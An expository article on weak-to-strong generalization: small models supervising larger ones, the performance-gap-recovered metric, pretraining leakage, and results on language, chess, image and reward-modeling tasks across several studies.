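# Weak-to-strong generalization on tasks requiring skills absent from pretraining

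## What it means for a skill to be absent from pretraining

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable machine-learning model trained on labels from a less capable model can become more accurate than the less capable one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the term. In the future, people may have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check, such as a million lines of complicated code. To study this problem with present-day models, the paper used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

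The large model has usually picked up some ability at the task during pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. The common explanation of weak-to-strong generalization is that the weak labels only draw out this existing ability. It is much less clear what happens when pretraining did not supply the skill, partly because "did not supply" covers several situations that lead to different results.

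### The three-model experiment

The experiment needs a task with known answers, a small pretrained model and a large one.

1. Split the training examples in two. Fine-tune the small model (that is, train it further on this one task) on the first half, with correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor predict answers for the second half, which it has never seen. These predictions are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong.
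3. Fine-tune the large model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.
5. Test all three models on further examples, scoring them against the correct answers.

Steps 4 and 5 use correct labels to measure the result, though nobody would have these labels in the situation the experiment imitates. On yes-or-no tasks, Burns and colleagues gave the student the supervisor's probabilities as labels, so the labels reflected the supervisor's uncertainty.

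They summarized the outcome as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose a model has to judge whether moves are strong or weak in a board game invented last week. The supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5. A student that stayed at 60% would score 0 and one that reached 80% would score 1.

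PGR doesn't show the size of the gap. A supervisor at 60%, a student at 61% and a ceiling at 62% also give 0.5. Its meaning also depends on what the ceiling measures. Burns and colleagues informally describe the ceiling as everything the strong model knows, which is fair when the model learned the skill in pretraining. If the large model learned Tarn from scratch in step 4, the ceiling instead measures how much it can learn from that many correct labels. If correct labels do not help the large model at all, student and ceiling both sit at chance, 50%, and the formula gives (50 − 60) / (50 − 60) = 1, a perfect score even though the student learned nothing. PGR is therefore useful only when the ceiling is above the supervisor.

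The measure is still in use. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR on a dataset of human preferences between chat replies was 0.23. A team of AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97 in five days.

### Why a gain is surprising

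Step 3 trains the student to reproduce the weak labels, including their mistakes. A student that did this perfectly would be exactly as accurate as its supervisor. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited training data, plain fine-tuning on weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

A 2025 forum post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot predict the typos, and so learns roughly what the corrected book would have taught. The post finds this explanation not quite satisfactory, since the reader could still treat typos as random noise and make them at the same rate. That concern applies to a student that samples its answers. A student that always gives its most probable answer will drop random errors as long as they stay in the minority,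 but it can still learn errors that follow a pattern.

Elicitation is one of two ways a student can outperform its supervisor. The student already has the target concept (the rule that correct labels follow), and the weak labels only indicate which of its abilities the task calls for. Burns et al. (2023) hoped for this, writing that the supervisor need not "teach the strong model new capabilities" and has only to "elicit what the strong model already knows." They reasoned that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) reproduces the effect in a simple mathematical model, where the student can beat a well-tuned supervisor if its pretrained features suit the task well enough, but never does if they suit it poorly.

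The other source needs no prior knowledge. The student learns the concept from the weak labels but not their errors. One way this can happen is through early stopping, which means ending training before the student fully fits the weak labels. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes networks whose inner layer is random and never trained, so nothing in them resembles pretraining. The student picks up the broad pattern in the labels first and the supervisor's mistakes later. If training stops in between, the student outperforms the supervisor, but if training continues indefinitely, the student ends up with exactly the supervisor's error. A limited supply of labels can have a similar effect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a student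 that has no more capacity than its supervisor and trains to the end. This student can still outperform the supervisor when there are enough weak labels to provide a signal but not so many that they pass on the supervisor's noise.

Accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether a gain came from fine-tuning that surfaced a latent ability or fine-tuning that taught a new one, and with a pretrained student both may contribute. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for this distinction. A more direct approach is to choose a skill the student does not have, which rules out elicitation only to the extent that the skill is fully absent.

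### Four kinds of absence

Tarn is new, so no document in any pretraining collection mentions it. How well a large language model could judge the game still depends on what makes a Tarn move strong, and the model could be anywhere from almost ready to hopeless.

Suppose first that strong Tarn moves are the ones that link a player's own stones and cut off the opponent's, much as in Go. The student was pretrained on a lot of text about Go, and its activations already track linking and cutting. Nobody has ever labeled a Tarn move, so the skill is *unlabeled*, but the student has the latent concept and only needs to learn that the task depends on it. Burns and colleagues tested a case like this with image models pretrained without category labels.

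A model can have a skill and still need labels to learn that a task calls for it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the experimenters defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. A language model can certainly detect the word "sun," but the method used no outside labels, the instructions asked only which poem was better, and the results were no better than guessing. The model lacked information about which concept was wanted, and even a poor supervisor could in principle provide that.

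A skill is *half-known* when the student represents the properties the skill depends on but has not learned how to combine them. For example, the student's activations might track a dozen general properties of a position, such as distance to the edge, room to move and stones under threat. A Tarn move is strong when a particular weighted sum of the twelve is close to zero, but pretraining has not taught the student the weights. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) formalizes this situation using inputs that are vectors with *d* coordinates and labels that depend on the input's component along one hidden direction. Pretraining has identified a much smaller subspace, of dimension *s*, that contains the direction, but not the direction itself. The number of weak labels the student then needs grows with *s* and not with *d*. *On the Blessing of Pre-training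 in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead formalizes partial knowledge as a starting direction that already lies within some fixed angle of the right one.

Now suppose that Tarn's inventor gave every cell a random point value, and that strong moves are those onto valuable cells. Nothing in human writing bears on these values, so the student has no relevant representation of them. The skill is still *learnable* from a few thousand labeled moves, because each cell's value shows up in the labels for that cell. Elicitation can't help here, so the student can only outperform the supervisor by failing to learn its errors. If the supervisor errs at random, most of the labels for a given cell are still right, and the student can outperform it. But if the supervisor consistently undervalues the corners, a student with enough data will undervalue them too.

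Finally, suppose a move is strong exactly when an even number of three secret cells are occupied. No single cell or pair of cells gives any hint of the answer. There are about 10.6 million possible triples. A program that checked every one could identify the right triple from a few dozen correct labels, but neural networks learn by following small improvements, and here there are hardly any to follow. The skill is *out of reach*, because a student trained on a few thousand examples may well stay at chance even if every label is correct. Yao and colleagues adapt a proof of this kind of failure to show that, for a concept with no simple trend to learn from, a randomly initialized student makes no progress on correct labels and so ends up worse than any supervisor that is better than guessing.

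Whether a concept is out of reach depends on the training method and the amount of data. Yao and colleagues allow the student a number of examples proportional to *d*. For the same broad family of concepts, Awano and Suzuki cite a requirement of roughly *d*<sup>*p*−1</sup> examples for standard training, where *p* is the order of the simplest trend in the concept. With *p* = 3 and *d* = 1,000, that is roughly a million examples, whereas a number proportional to *d* might be a few thousand. A student with a million examples could learn the concept. This is one reason researchers can prove both that a student without pretraining fails and that it succeeds.

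### Finding out what the student already has

The zero-shot baseline helps to place a real task among these kinds. It is the strong model's accuracy on the task with no task-specific training, usually from a written instruction alone. Comparing the student with this baseline shows whether training improved the model. If the strong model could already judge 72% of Tarn moves correctly from a description of the rules, then a student at 70% is less accurate than the model was before training, even though its PGR is still 0.5.

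A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's frozen internal activations. If a probe judges Tarn moves well after a handful of correct labels, the activations already contained the relevant features in a form that a linear classifier can use. But a probe can miss knowledge that the model holds in another form. In the half-known version of Tarn, a weighted sum that is too high is as bad as one that is too low, and a linear classifier on the twelve properties cannot express that. A probe can also succeed where pretraining contributed nothing. The networks that Oliveira and Paquette study amount to linear classifiers on random features, and they learn their targets well given enough width and data. A sensible control is to give the same labels to an untrained copy of the network. On Tarn, one would expect roughly the following results.

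| Kind of absence | Linear probe, few correct labels | Fine-tuning, many correct labels | Untrained copy, same many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled | Well above chance | High | Lower |
| Half-known | Possibly near chance | High | Lower |
| Learnable | Near chance | High | About as high |
| Out of reach | Chance | Chance | Chance |

Experiments seldom report all three columns, so it is often a matter of judgment which kind of absence a given result concerns.

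### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues called one weakness of their experiments "pretraining leakage." Their models' pretraining data came largely from people, and it already contained examples of people doing many of the test tasks or similar ones. Simple science questions like those in one of their datasets were very likely in the training text in some form, perhaps on a forum or with slightly different wording. The large model had therefore been trained on competent performance before any weak supervision, which may have made its abilities artificially easy to elicit.

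Leakage varies in degree, and the most direct form is an exact copy of the test answers. Wen and colleagues took care that memorized pretraining data would not solve their tasks. Text in which people do something similar well is far harder to exclude. Although Tarn is only a week old, its Go-like version leaks in this way, through text that shows skilled Go play.

This matters because the experiment is meant to stand in for systems that may have skills no human text displays. The forum post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* argues that if weak labels work by steering the student toward the closest good behavior in its pretraining data, they can raise it roughly to the level of the best behavior in that data and no higher. In many fields, that is the level of a top human expert. Any gain beyond it would need a different explanation, such as a built-in tendency of the network to generalize well.

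However, a model can have a skill that is missing from human text. Burns and colleagues expect that superhuman abilities may come from self-supervised learning, or from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error rather than by copying people. Such a skill would be unlabeled in the sense used above, because the model already has it and the human supervisor only needs to bring it out. They suspect this is harder than bringing out a skill that people demonstrate in the training data. Instilling a skill the model lacks altogether is a different problem, and such a skill is either learnable or out of reach.

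Pretraining on human text could also make a human supervisor's errors easier to learn. The text is full of human mistakes, and a future model may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person is wrong. The students in the 2023 experiments had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of small language models, so they may have been less likely to copy their supervisors' errors than a superhuman model would be to copy ours.

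## Language, chess and image tasks with different exposure in pretraining

The 2023 experiments included tasks with very different exposure in pretraining. The language tasks were the most susceptible to pretraining leakage. For chess, the pretraining text contained game records, which show what good players did but not whether a better move was available. For images, Burns and colleagues used models that had seen neither category labels nor text. There were gains in all three settings, and the image students did better than many of the chess students. If weak labels worked only by drawing out behavior already shown in the pretraining data, the gains should have been largest for language and absent for images.

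### Language benchmarks

The supervisors and students for the language and chess tasks were base models from the GPT-4 family, which had only been pretrained. The largest, GPT-4, took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

The 22 language datasets came from public benchmarks on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects. Burns and colleagues turned them into yes-or-no tasks. A multiple-choice question such as "Which gas do plants absorb?" becomes two or more question-and-answer pairs, such as one with "carbon dioxide" and one with "helium." The model then judges whether each answer is right. The classes were roughly balanced, so guessing scores about 50%.

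PGR was above 0.2 even when the supervisor was very weak and the student was trained with many orders of magnitude more compute. For the largest students, it was often above 0.5. Larger students also reproduced fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them.

The largest models needed little training to do these tasks. On seven of the datasets, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning on correct labels with showing the model five solved examples in the prompt. For the largest models, the five examples often worked about as well. Linear probes give a less complete picture of prior knowledge. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of the tasks, against 82% for full fine-tuning. When the model was first fine-tuned on weak labels, these probes reached 78%. The weak labels therefore made the target concept easier to read from the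 activations, but the student's answers did not show the full improvement.

Other groups have since found the effect in models with published weights. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. The Llama model outperformed its supervisor on 21 of the 25 datasets. On the other four, all the models were already nearly perfect.

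Neither result shows how much of a high PGR the student already had before it trained on weak labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) also reports the untrained model's accuracy, averaged over five multiple-choice benchmarks. In the rows below, the student trains on a random selection of weak labels.

| | OLMo2, 1B supervising 13B | Qwen3, 0.6B supervising 14B |
|---|---|---|
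| Supervisor | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Strong model, untrained | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Strong student | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Strong ceiling | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| PGR of the untrained model | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| PGR of the student | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 0.12 | 0.87 |

The PGR rows apply the usual formula to Uzunoğlu and colleagues' figures. The last row gives their preferred measure, which replaces the supervisor's accuracy in the formula with the untrained student's. The OLMo2 student has a PGR of 0.83, yet training on weak labels improved its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The gap is wider than in the 2023 experiments because these supervisors had no task training, but the same problem arises wherever the strong model can already do the task.

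The OLMo2 student did much better when Uzunoğlu and colleagues selected its labels. They trained a small network, called the trust function, to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each weak label was correct. Training on the highest-scoring labels brought the student to 80.9%, close to the ceiling. They trained the trust function using correct labels from a different multiple-choice benchmark, so the method needs reliable labels for a related task.

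Their mathematics results are the clearest sign of elicitation. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 18.9% on the test problems before training. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that matched labels produced by the same model, and its score rose to 26.8%. With correct labels, it reached 28.4%. A model's own labels cannot supply knowledge it lacks, so most of that improvement must have come from abilities it already had.

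Elicitation may not explain everything on language tasks, though. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares it with the transfer of complementary knowledge, which the supervisor has and the student lacks. Across 15 datasets, students were right on 59% of the training examples that tested for complementary knowledge and 56% of those that tested for elicitation. The 56% is more impressive, because students had to go against the supervisor's labels to get those examples right, while they could get the others right by copying the labels. The averages also leave out some supervisors that were initially less accurate than the student, because training on their labels made the student worse.

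### The confidence loss

To discourage students from copying errors, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), h(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to x is yes, and w(x) is the supervisor's. The student's current answer, h(x), is 1 (yes) if f(x) is above a threshold and 0 (no) otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

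The formula is equivalent to training on a blend of the two answers, (1 − α)w(x) + αh(x). Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, but the student leans toward yes, which counts as 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training pushes the student toward yes even though the weak label was no. At this setting, the target favors the student's own answer even if the supervisor is certain of the opposite.

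For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The student also copied far fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few of the most successful cases, it agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

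The added term contains almost no information about the task. It increases the student's confidence in its existing predictions, whether they are right or wrong. When the student and supervisor disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Favoring the student's answers therefore improves overall accuracy only if the student is right in more than half of these disagreements, which means it is already more accurate than the supervisor. The confidence loss can preserve and increase that advantage, but the student must first gain it some other way.

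In the Go-like version of Tarn, a student that already tracks linking and cutting, probably from pretraining, might start using them to judge moves after a few hundred weak labels. The loss would then help it ignore the supervisor's blunders. In the version with random cell values, the loss would make the student more confident in any consistent mistake it had learned from the supervisor, though it could still help against random mistakes.

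The threshold does add one piece of outside information. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half the examples in each batch counted as yes, the true proportion in their balanced datasets. This usually made little difference but helped substantially in a few cases. It is practical only when there are few possible answers, which rules out tasks like choosing a chess move.

EleutherAI found only weak evidence that the confidence loss helps with its smaller models. The loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is roughly what would be expected from the 2023 curves for models of that size. The team also had a trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement. The team suggests that after many rounds the student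 might settle on the most prominent pattern in its representations, even if that pattern is unrelated to the task.

### Chess puzzles

In the chess experiment, a model is given the moves that led to a position and has to write the best next move. Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers and the student on another 50,000 with the supervisor's answers. They used 5,000 puzzles for testing.

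PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 0.4 for some pairs in which the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as students grew, the reverse of the pattern in language. This is partly a result of how PGR is calculated. If a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and every student it trains solves 25%, PGR is 0.25 for a student with a ceiling of 40% and 0.1 for one with a ceiling of 70%. The students' accuracy did level off like this when the gap between supervisor and student was large.

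Chess was in the pretraining data, so these results do not show that students gain little on a skill missing from pretraining. The data included game records in the same notation as the puzzles, all from games between players with an Elo rating of 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. A model that continues such a record already tends to write moves a good player would make. Burns and colleagues measured how well models solved the puzzles without finetuning and found that this zero-shot baseline improved with model size. Some students with much weaker supervisors ended up below the baseline, so they would have solved more puzzles without finetuning.

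In the terms used earlier, chess was somewhere between unlabeled and half-known. The models had learned to predict good human moves, while the puzzles required the best move, which is often but not always the same. Training on weak labels failed to elicit this knowledge when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. Copying the supervisor doesn't fully explain the failure, because larger students' answers matched their supervisors' less often than smaller students' answers did.

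Burns and colleagues got better results with bootstrapping, using two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student. The smallest model labels chess puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels a new set of 50,000 puzzles for the next, up to the final student.

To see why this can work, suppose four models of increasing size have ceilings of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and each step from one to the next has a PGR of 0.4.

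1. The second model reaches 20 + 0.4 × (40 − 20) = 28%.
2. The third reaches 28 + 0.4 × (60 − 28) = 40.8%.
3. The fourth reaches 40.8 + 0.4 × (80 − 40.8) = 56.5%.

That is a PGR of 0.61 from the first model to the fourth. A direct jump with a PGR of 0.05 would bring the fourth model to only 23%. The example is optimistic because each intermediate model falls short of its ceiling, which widens the gap at every step.

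With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising with student size instead of leveling off as it had with plain training. Bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks in preliminary tests. That makes sense, since PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student grew, so smaller steps could help less.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues combine the same idea with their trust function. Each trained student becomes the next supervisor, and at every step the next student trains only on the labels that the trust function scores highest. They report that this chain outperforms direct training as students get larger. They also test chess puzzles, on which every untrained model scored 0.0%. This more likely means that the models did not give their answers in the required form than that they lacked the skill, because a typical position has around thirty legal moves and a player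 who picked among them at random would solve a few percent of the puzzles. The score is therefore not good evidence that the puzzles fill the gap in the 2023 experiment, which did not test a skill absent from pretraining. The trust function for chess also learned from correct answers to puzzles from the same collection, so this is a less demanding test than one with weak labels alone.

### Images without labels

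The image experiment comes closest to removing pretraining leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and the task was to sort photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet dataset. The students were two versions of DINO, a vision model that learns from images alone. One was built on ResNet-50 and the other on ViT-B/8, a vision transformer. Burns and colleagues left the DINO models unchanged and trained linear probes on their activations, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, then tested the probes on another 10,000.

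| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (AlexNet) | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Strong student | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Strong ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 4.1 / 7.1 = 0.58 | 7.6 / 18.3 = 0.42 |

Whether the students already had the concept depends on what DINO learned in pretraining. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained it on ImageNet's images without the labels. They took several crops of each photograph and trained the network to match its output for a small crop to the output of a slowly changing copy of itself for a larger crop. To do this well, the network has to detect what the crops have in common, which is often the object in the photograph.

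Caron and colleagues then tested how well the resulting features separated the categories. They stored the features of labeled images and classified each new image by a vote among its nearest neighbors, which requires no further training. This method classified 77.4% of images correctly with ViT-B/8 and 67.5% with ResNet-50, so DINO had in effect grouped images by category without using labels. A linear probe trained on correct labels reached 80.1% and 75.3%.

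AlexNet's labels only had to name those groups. Suppose AlexNet labels 57% of the images in a group of terriers correctly and gives the rest various other labels. A classifier that treats the group as a unit will label them all as terriers, including the ones AlexNet got wrong.

The categories were therefore a latent concept, and the skill was unlabeled in the sense used above. The experiment shows that weak labels can elicit a concept that nobody had demonstrated to the student, a possibility that leakage had put in doubt. It does not show a student learning a new visual concept from a weak supervisor. Leakage was also not entirely absent. DINO never saw the labels, but people had assembled ImageNet category by category, which made the categories easier to discover than they would be in an arbitrary collection of photographs.

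The ceilings are also lower than they might be. The 2023 probes were trained on 40,000 labeled images, while ImageNet's training set has 1.28 million. Using the accuracies from Caron and colleagues as the ceilings lowers PGR to about 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.32 for ViT-B/8. These figures are approximate because the test images differed slightly, but they suggest that the students recovered less of DINO's latent ability than the original PGRs imply.

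Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, repeated the experiment with a different kind of probe and beat the 64.2% for ViT-B/8. Their probe averages the outputs of 100 linear classifiers. They also reversed the usual training objective, so that it minimizes KL(s‖w), a measure of how far the student's predictions s are from the weak labels w. For this procedure, they proved that

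student's error ≤ supervisor's error − KL(s‖w) + a small remainder

where error means average cross-entropy against the correct answers, KL is also an average, and the remainder shrinks as the number of classifiers grows. The student improves by at least as much as it still disagrees with the supervisor after training. If it can copy the supervisor perfectly, the disagreement is zero and the theorem promises nothing.

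The proof assumes that some classifier on top of the student's frozen features gives exactly the right answers, so the concept must already be latent in those features. This did not quite hold for the real models, which made errors even when trained on correct labels, and the measured gains were smaller than the disagreement. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju scored the models against the best strong model's predictions instead of the true labels, the gains came closer to the theory.

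*Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is harder to compare because its students that beat ordinary training on correct labels received those labels as well as the supervisor's. Only its results with the supervisor's labels alone are relevant here. The student in those experiments was a vision transformer that had learned to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet images, again without labels. On ImageNet, a supervisor with 80.4% accuracy produced a student with 82.3%, compared with 83.5% for the same model trained on correct labels, which is a PGR of 0.62. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs sorted by species, the figures were 67.4%, 71.6% and 75.3%, for a PGR of 0.53.

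The student was pretrained on ImageNet images, so it had less exposure to the iNaturalist task, and its PGR there was slightly lower. This is consistent with exposure helping, but two datasets are weak evidence. Both PGRs may also be too high. In experiments of this type, the supervisor often labels the same images it was trained on, where it is far more accurate than on new ones. If that happened here, the labels were better than the supervisor's test accuracy suggests.

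Guo and colleagues also modified the confidence loss so that α varies from image to image. Their stated aim was to let the student rely on its own answer when that answer is more trustworthy. But the published formula for α simplifies to q / (p + q), where p is the probability the student gives to its own top answer and q is the probability it gives to the supervisor's. This equals one half when the two agree and falls toward zero when the student confidently disagrees, which seems to be the opposite of that aim. The modified loss still did slightly better than the original, scoring 82.5% against 82.4% on ImageNet and 72.0% against 71.7% on iNaturalist.

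A later study, *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025), uses CLIP as the student. CLIP learns from images paired with text, so its pretraining can include the category names. In terms of leakage, this makes it closer to the language experiments than to DINO.

### Comparing the tasks

| | Language | Chess | Images (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure in pretraining | Probably similar questions and answers | Games by strong players | Images without labels |
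| Possible answers | 2 | Any legal move | 1,000 |
| What the student trained | The whole model | The whole model | A linear probe |
| Early stopping on weak labels | Yes | No | No, a fixed number of passes |
| PGR with plain training | Above 0.2, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Near 0 to above 0.4 | 0.42 and 0.58 |

The DINO students improved even though their pretraining included no category labels, so gains do not require pretraining data that demonstrates the task. Exposure to a task in pretraining also does not guarantee a gain, since some chess students did worse than they would have without training, and reward modeling reached a PGR of only about 0.1 with the same family of models.

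This comparison cannot show how much exposure matters, because too much else changes between columns. A linear probe is far less able to fit a supervisor's mistakes than a whole network, which may have helped the image students. AlexNet also has a very different architecture from a vision transformer, so its mistakes may be hard to reproduce from DINO's features. In chess, a wrong label could be any of dozens of moves, and the student trained for five epochs without early stopping. Any of these differences could affect PGR as much as exposure does.

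All three tasks also drew on something the student already had, whether knowledge of science questions, a sense of which chess moves are good, or a way of grouping photographs. None tested a learnable skill that was completely new to the student. A fairer test of exposure would keep the task, labels and architecture fixed and vary only the amount of pretraining.

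## Reward modeling, where the gains were small

The third task in the 2023 experiments was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. The students came from the same GPT-4 family as those that did well on the language benchmarks, but they usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Burns and colleagues listed this difference as an open question. The students may have lacked the concept of "the reply people prefer," or had it in a form that weak labels could not bring out. A low PGR can also have causes unrelated to what the student knows.

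### What a reward model predicts

A reward model scores a possible reply to a conversation. Developers use these scores to train chat assistants by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. To build the reward model, people choose the better of two replies to the same message, and the model learns to give the chosen reply a higher score.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from pairwise comparisons:

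P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply the person chose, which is 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B.

In the weak-to-strong version, the label is the supervisor's probability *q* that A is better. If the student's probability is *p*, its penalty is

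−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so training again rewards copying the supervisor. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reply that people chose gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

### The ChatGPT experiment

Burns and colleagues used a private collection of comparisons that OpenAI had gathered to train ChatGPT's reward models. They replaced the last layer of each language model, which normally scores every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number. They trained the supervisor on half the comparisons with human labels, then used it to label the other half for the student. The student trained on these for a single pass. The researchers did not use the resulting reward models to train an assistant, so they measured only the reward models' accuracy.

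PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the student was only slightly larger than the supervisor. In chess, some closely matched pairs reached 0.4.

Bootstrapping through intermediate models helped in chess but made no difference in reward modeling, which is slightly odd. Suppose four models have ceilings of 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, and every step has a PGR of 0.1. Three steps then bring the last model to 62.8%, while a direct jump brings it to 61.5%. The tests were preliminary, and a difference of about one point is easy to miss. A student trained on weak labels may also pass on inherited errors, making it a worse supervisor than its accuracy suggests.

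### Overfitting within one epoch

Test accuracy typically rose throughout training when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first but began to fall well before the end of the epoch.

The students saw each comparison only once, so the decline cannot be the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it has seen many times. They must have learned something about the supervisor's errors that carried over to new pairs. For example, a supervisor might favor replies that answer the question but also favor long ones. A student could learn the first preference early and the second later, and then start choosing long replies that people disliked.

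Burns and colleagues measured how much overfitting hurt the students by stopping each one at its most accurate point, which requires correct labels and so is not a usable method. This raised PGR on reward modeling by about 0.05. They add that such gains are slightly overstated, because the best of many noisy measurements will look better than it is. On the language tasks, ideal stopping raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with the end of training. Overfitting therefore lowered PGR more on the language tasks, where the overall results were much better, so it can't be the main reason reward modeling did worse.

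More training makes the problem worse. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained reward models on CAI-Harmless, a public dataset of paired replies in which one is less harmful. They used 4,000 pairs to train the supervisor, 4,000 for the weak labels and 4,000 for testing. The students became less accurate as the number of epochs increased. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, eventually fell below its supervisor, the much smaller GPT-2-Base, which scored 90.95%. Copying alone cannot explain this, because a perfect copy would be as accurate as the supervisor. GPT-2-XL had probably memorized individual labels as well, since it made several passes over only 4,000 pairs.

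They also proved a bound on how far the student can move from its supervisor in either direction:

supervisor's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√D

Error here is the average divergence from the correct answers, D is the average divergence between the supervisor's predictions and the student's, and C is a constant. Training on weak labels reduces D, which narrows the range around the supervisor's error in which the student's error can fall. The student can only be much better than its supervisor if their predictions still differ after training, and the bound doesn't guarantee that this difference will make the student more accurate.

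### Generative finetuning

The most effective usable method in the ChatGPT experiment was generative finetuning. Before training on any weak labels, the student trained as an ordinary language model on the text of the comparison data. It learned to predict both the preferred and the rejected replies, with nothing in the text to mark which ones people had chosen.

The reasoning was that the concept might be present in the student but not prominent. Earlier work found that a language model trained to predict online reviews learns to represent their sentiment clearly, even without labels marking them as positive or negative. Training on assistant replies might similarly make their quality more prominent.

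Generative finetuning raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. It also improved models trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues applied it to the ceiling model before calculating PGR. PGR also improved when they applied generative finetuning to the supervisors. Combined with ideal stopping, the method brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, comparable to the results in language and chess.

Burns and colleagues point out that this may involve a kind of pretraining leakage. Some replies came from people or stronger models. Suppose a stronger model wrote three of the four replies to a question and a weak model wrote the other. A student that learns to predict all four will find the stronger model's style more probable. If people also tend to prefer that model's replies, the student can use a reply's probability as a clue to whether people liked it. It would have learned something about preferences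 from the data, not only from pretraining. The researchers suggested collecting replies only from weaker models to rule this out, but left that for future work.

A simpler possible explanation is that generative finetuning made the models familiar with the format of conversations with an assistant, since base models may have had little exposure to it. That could help even if the finetuning taught them nothing about quality.

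### Results on public preference data

Other researchers cannot check the ChatGPT result directly because the data are private. Their results on public data are mixed, and generally better.

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) also trained reward models on CAI-Harmless, using GPT-2 models and two larger OPT models from Meta. The students outperformed their supervisors in most cases. In a related experiment, they trained the language models directly to favor the preferred replies, without a separate reward model. Adding an intermediate model between the supervisor and the final student, Mistral-7B, improved accuracy here, unlike in the ChatGPT experiment.

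CAI-Harmless is an easy dataset, though. Yao and colleagues report that a 70-million-parameter Pythia model reached 92.45% accuracy after training on 4,000 correct labels. A model that small can hardly have a deep understanding of harm, so some simple feature of the text probably predicts most of the labels.

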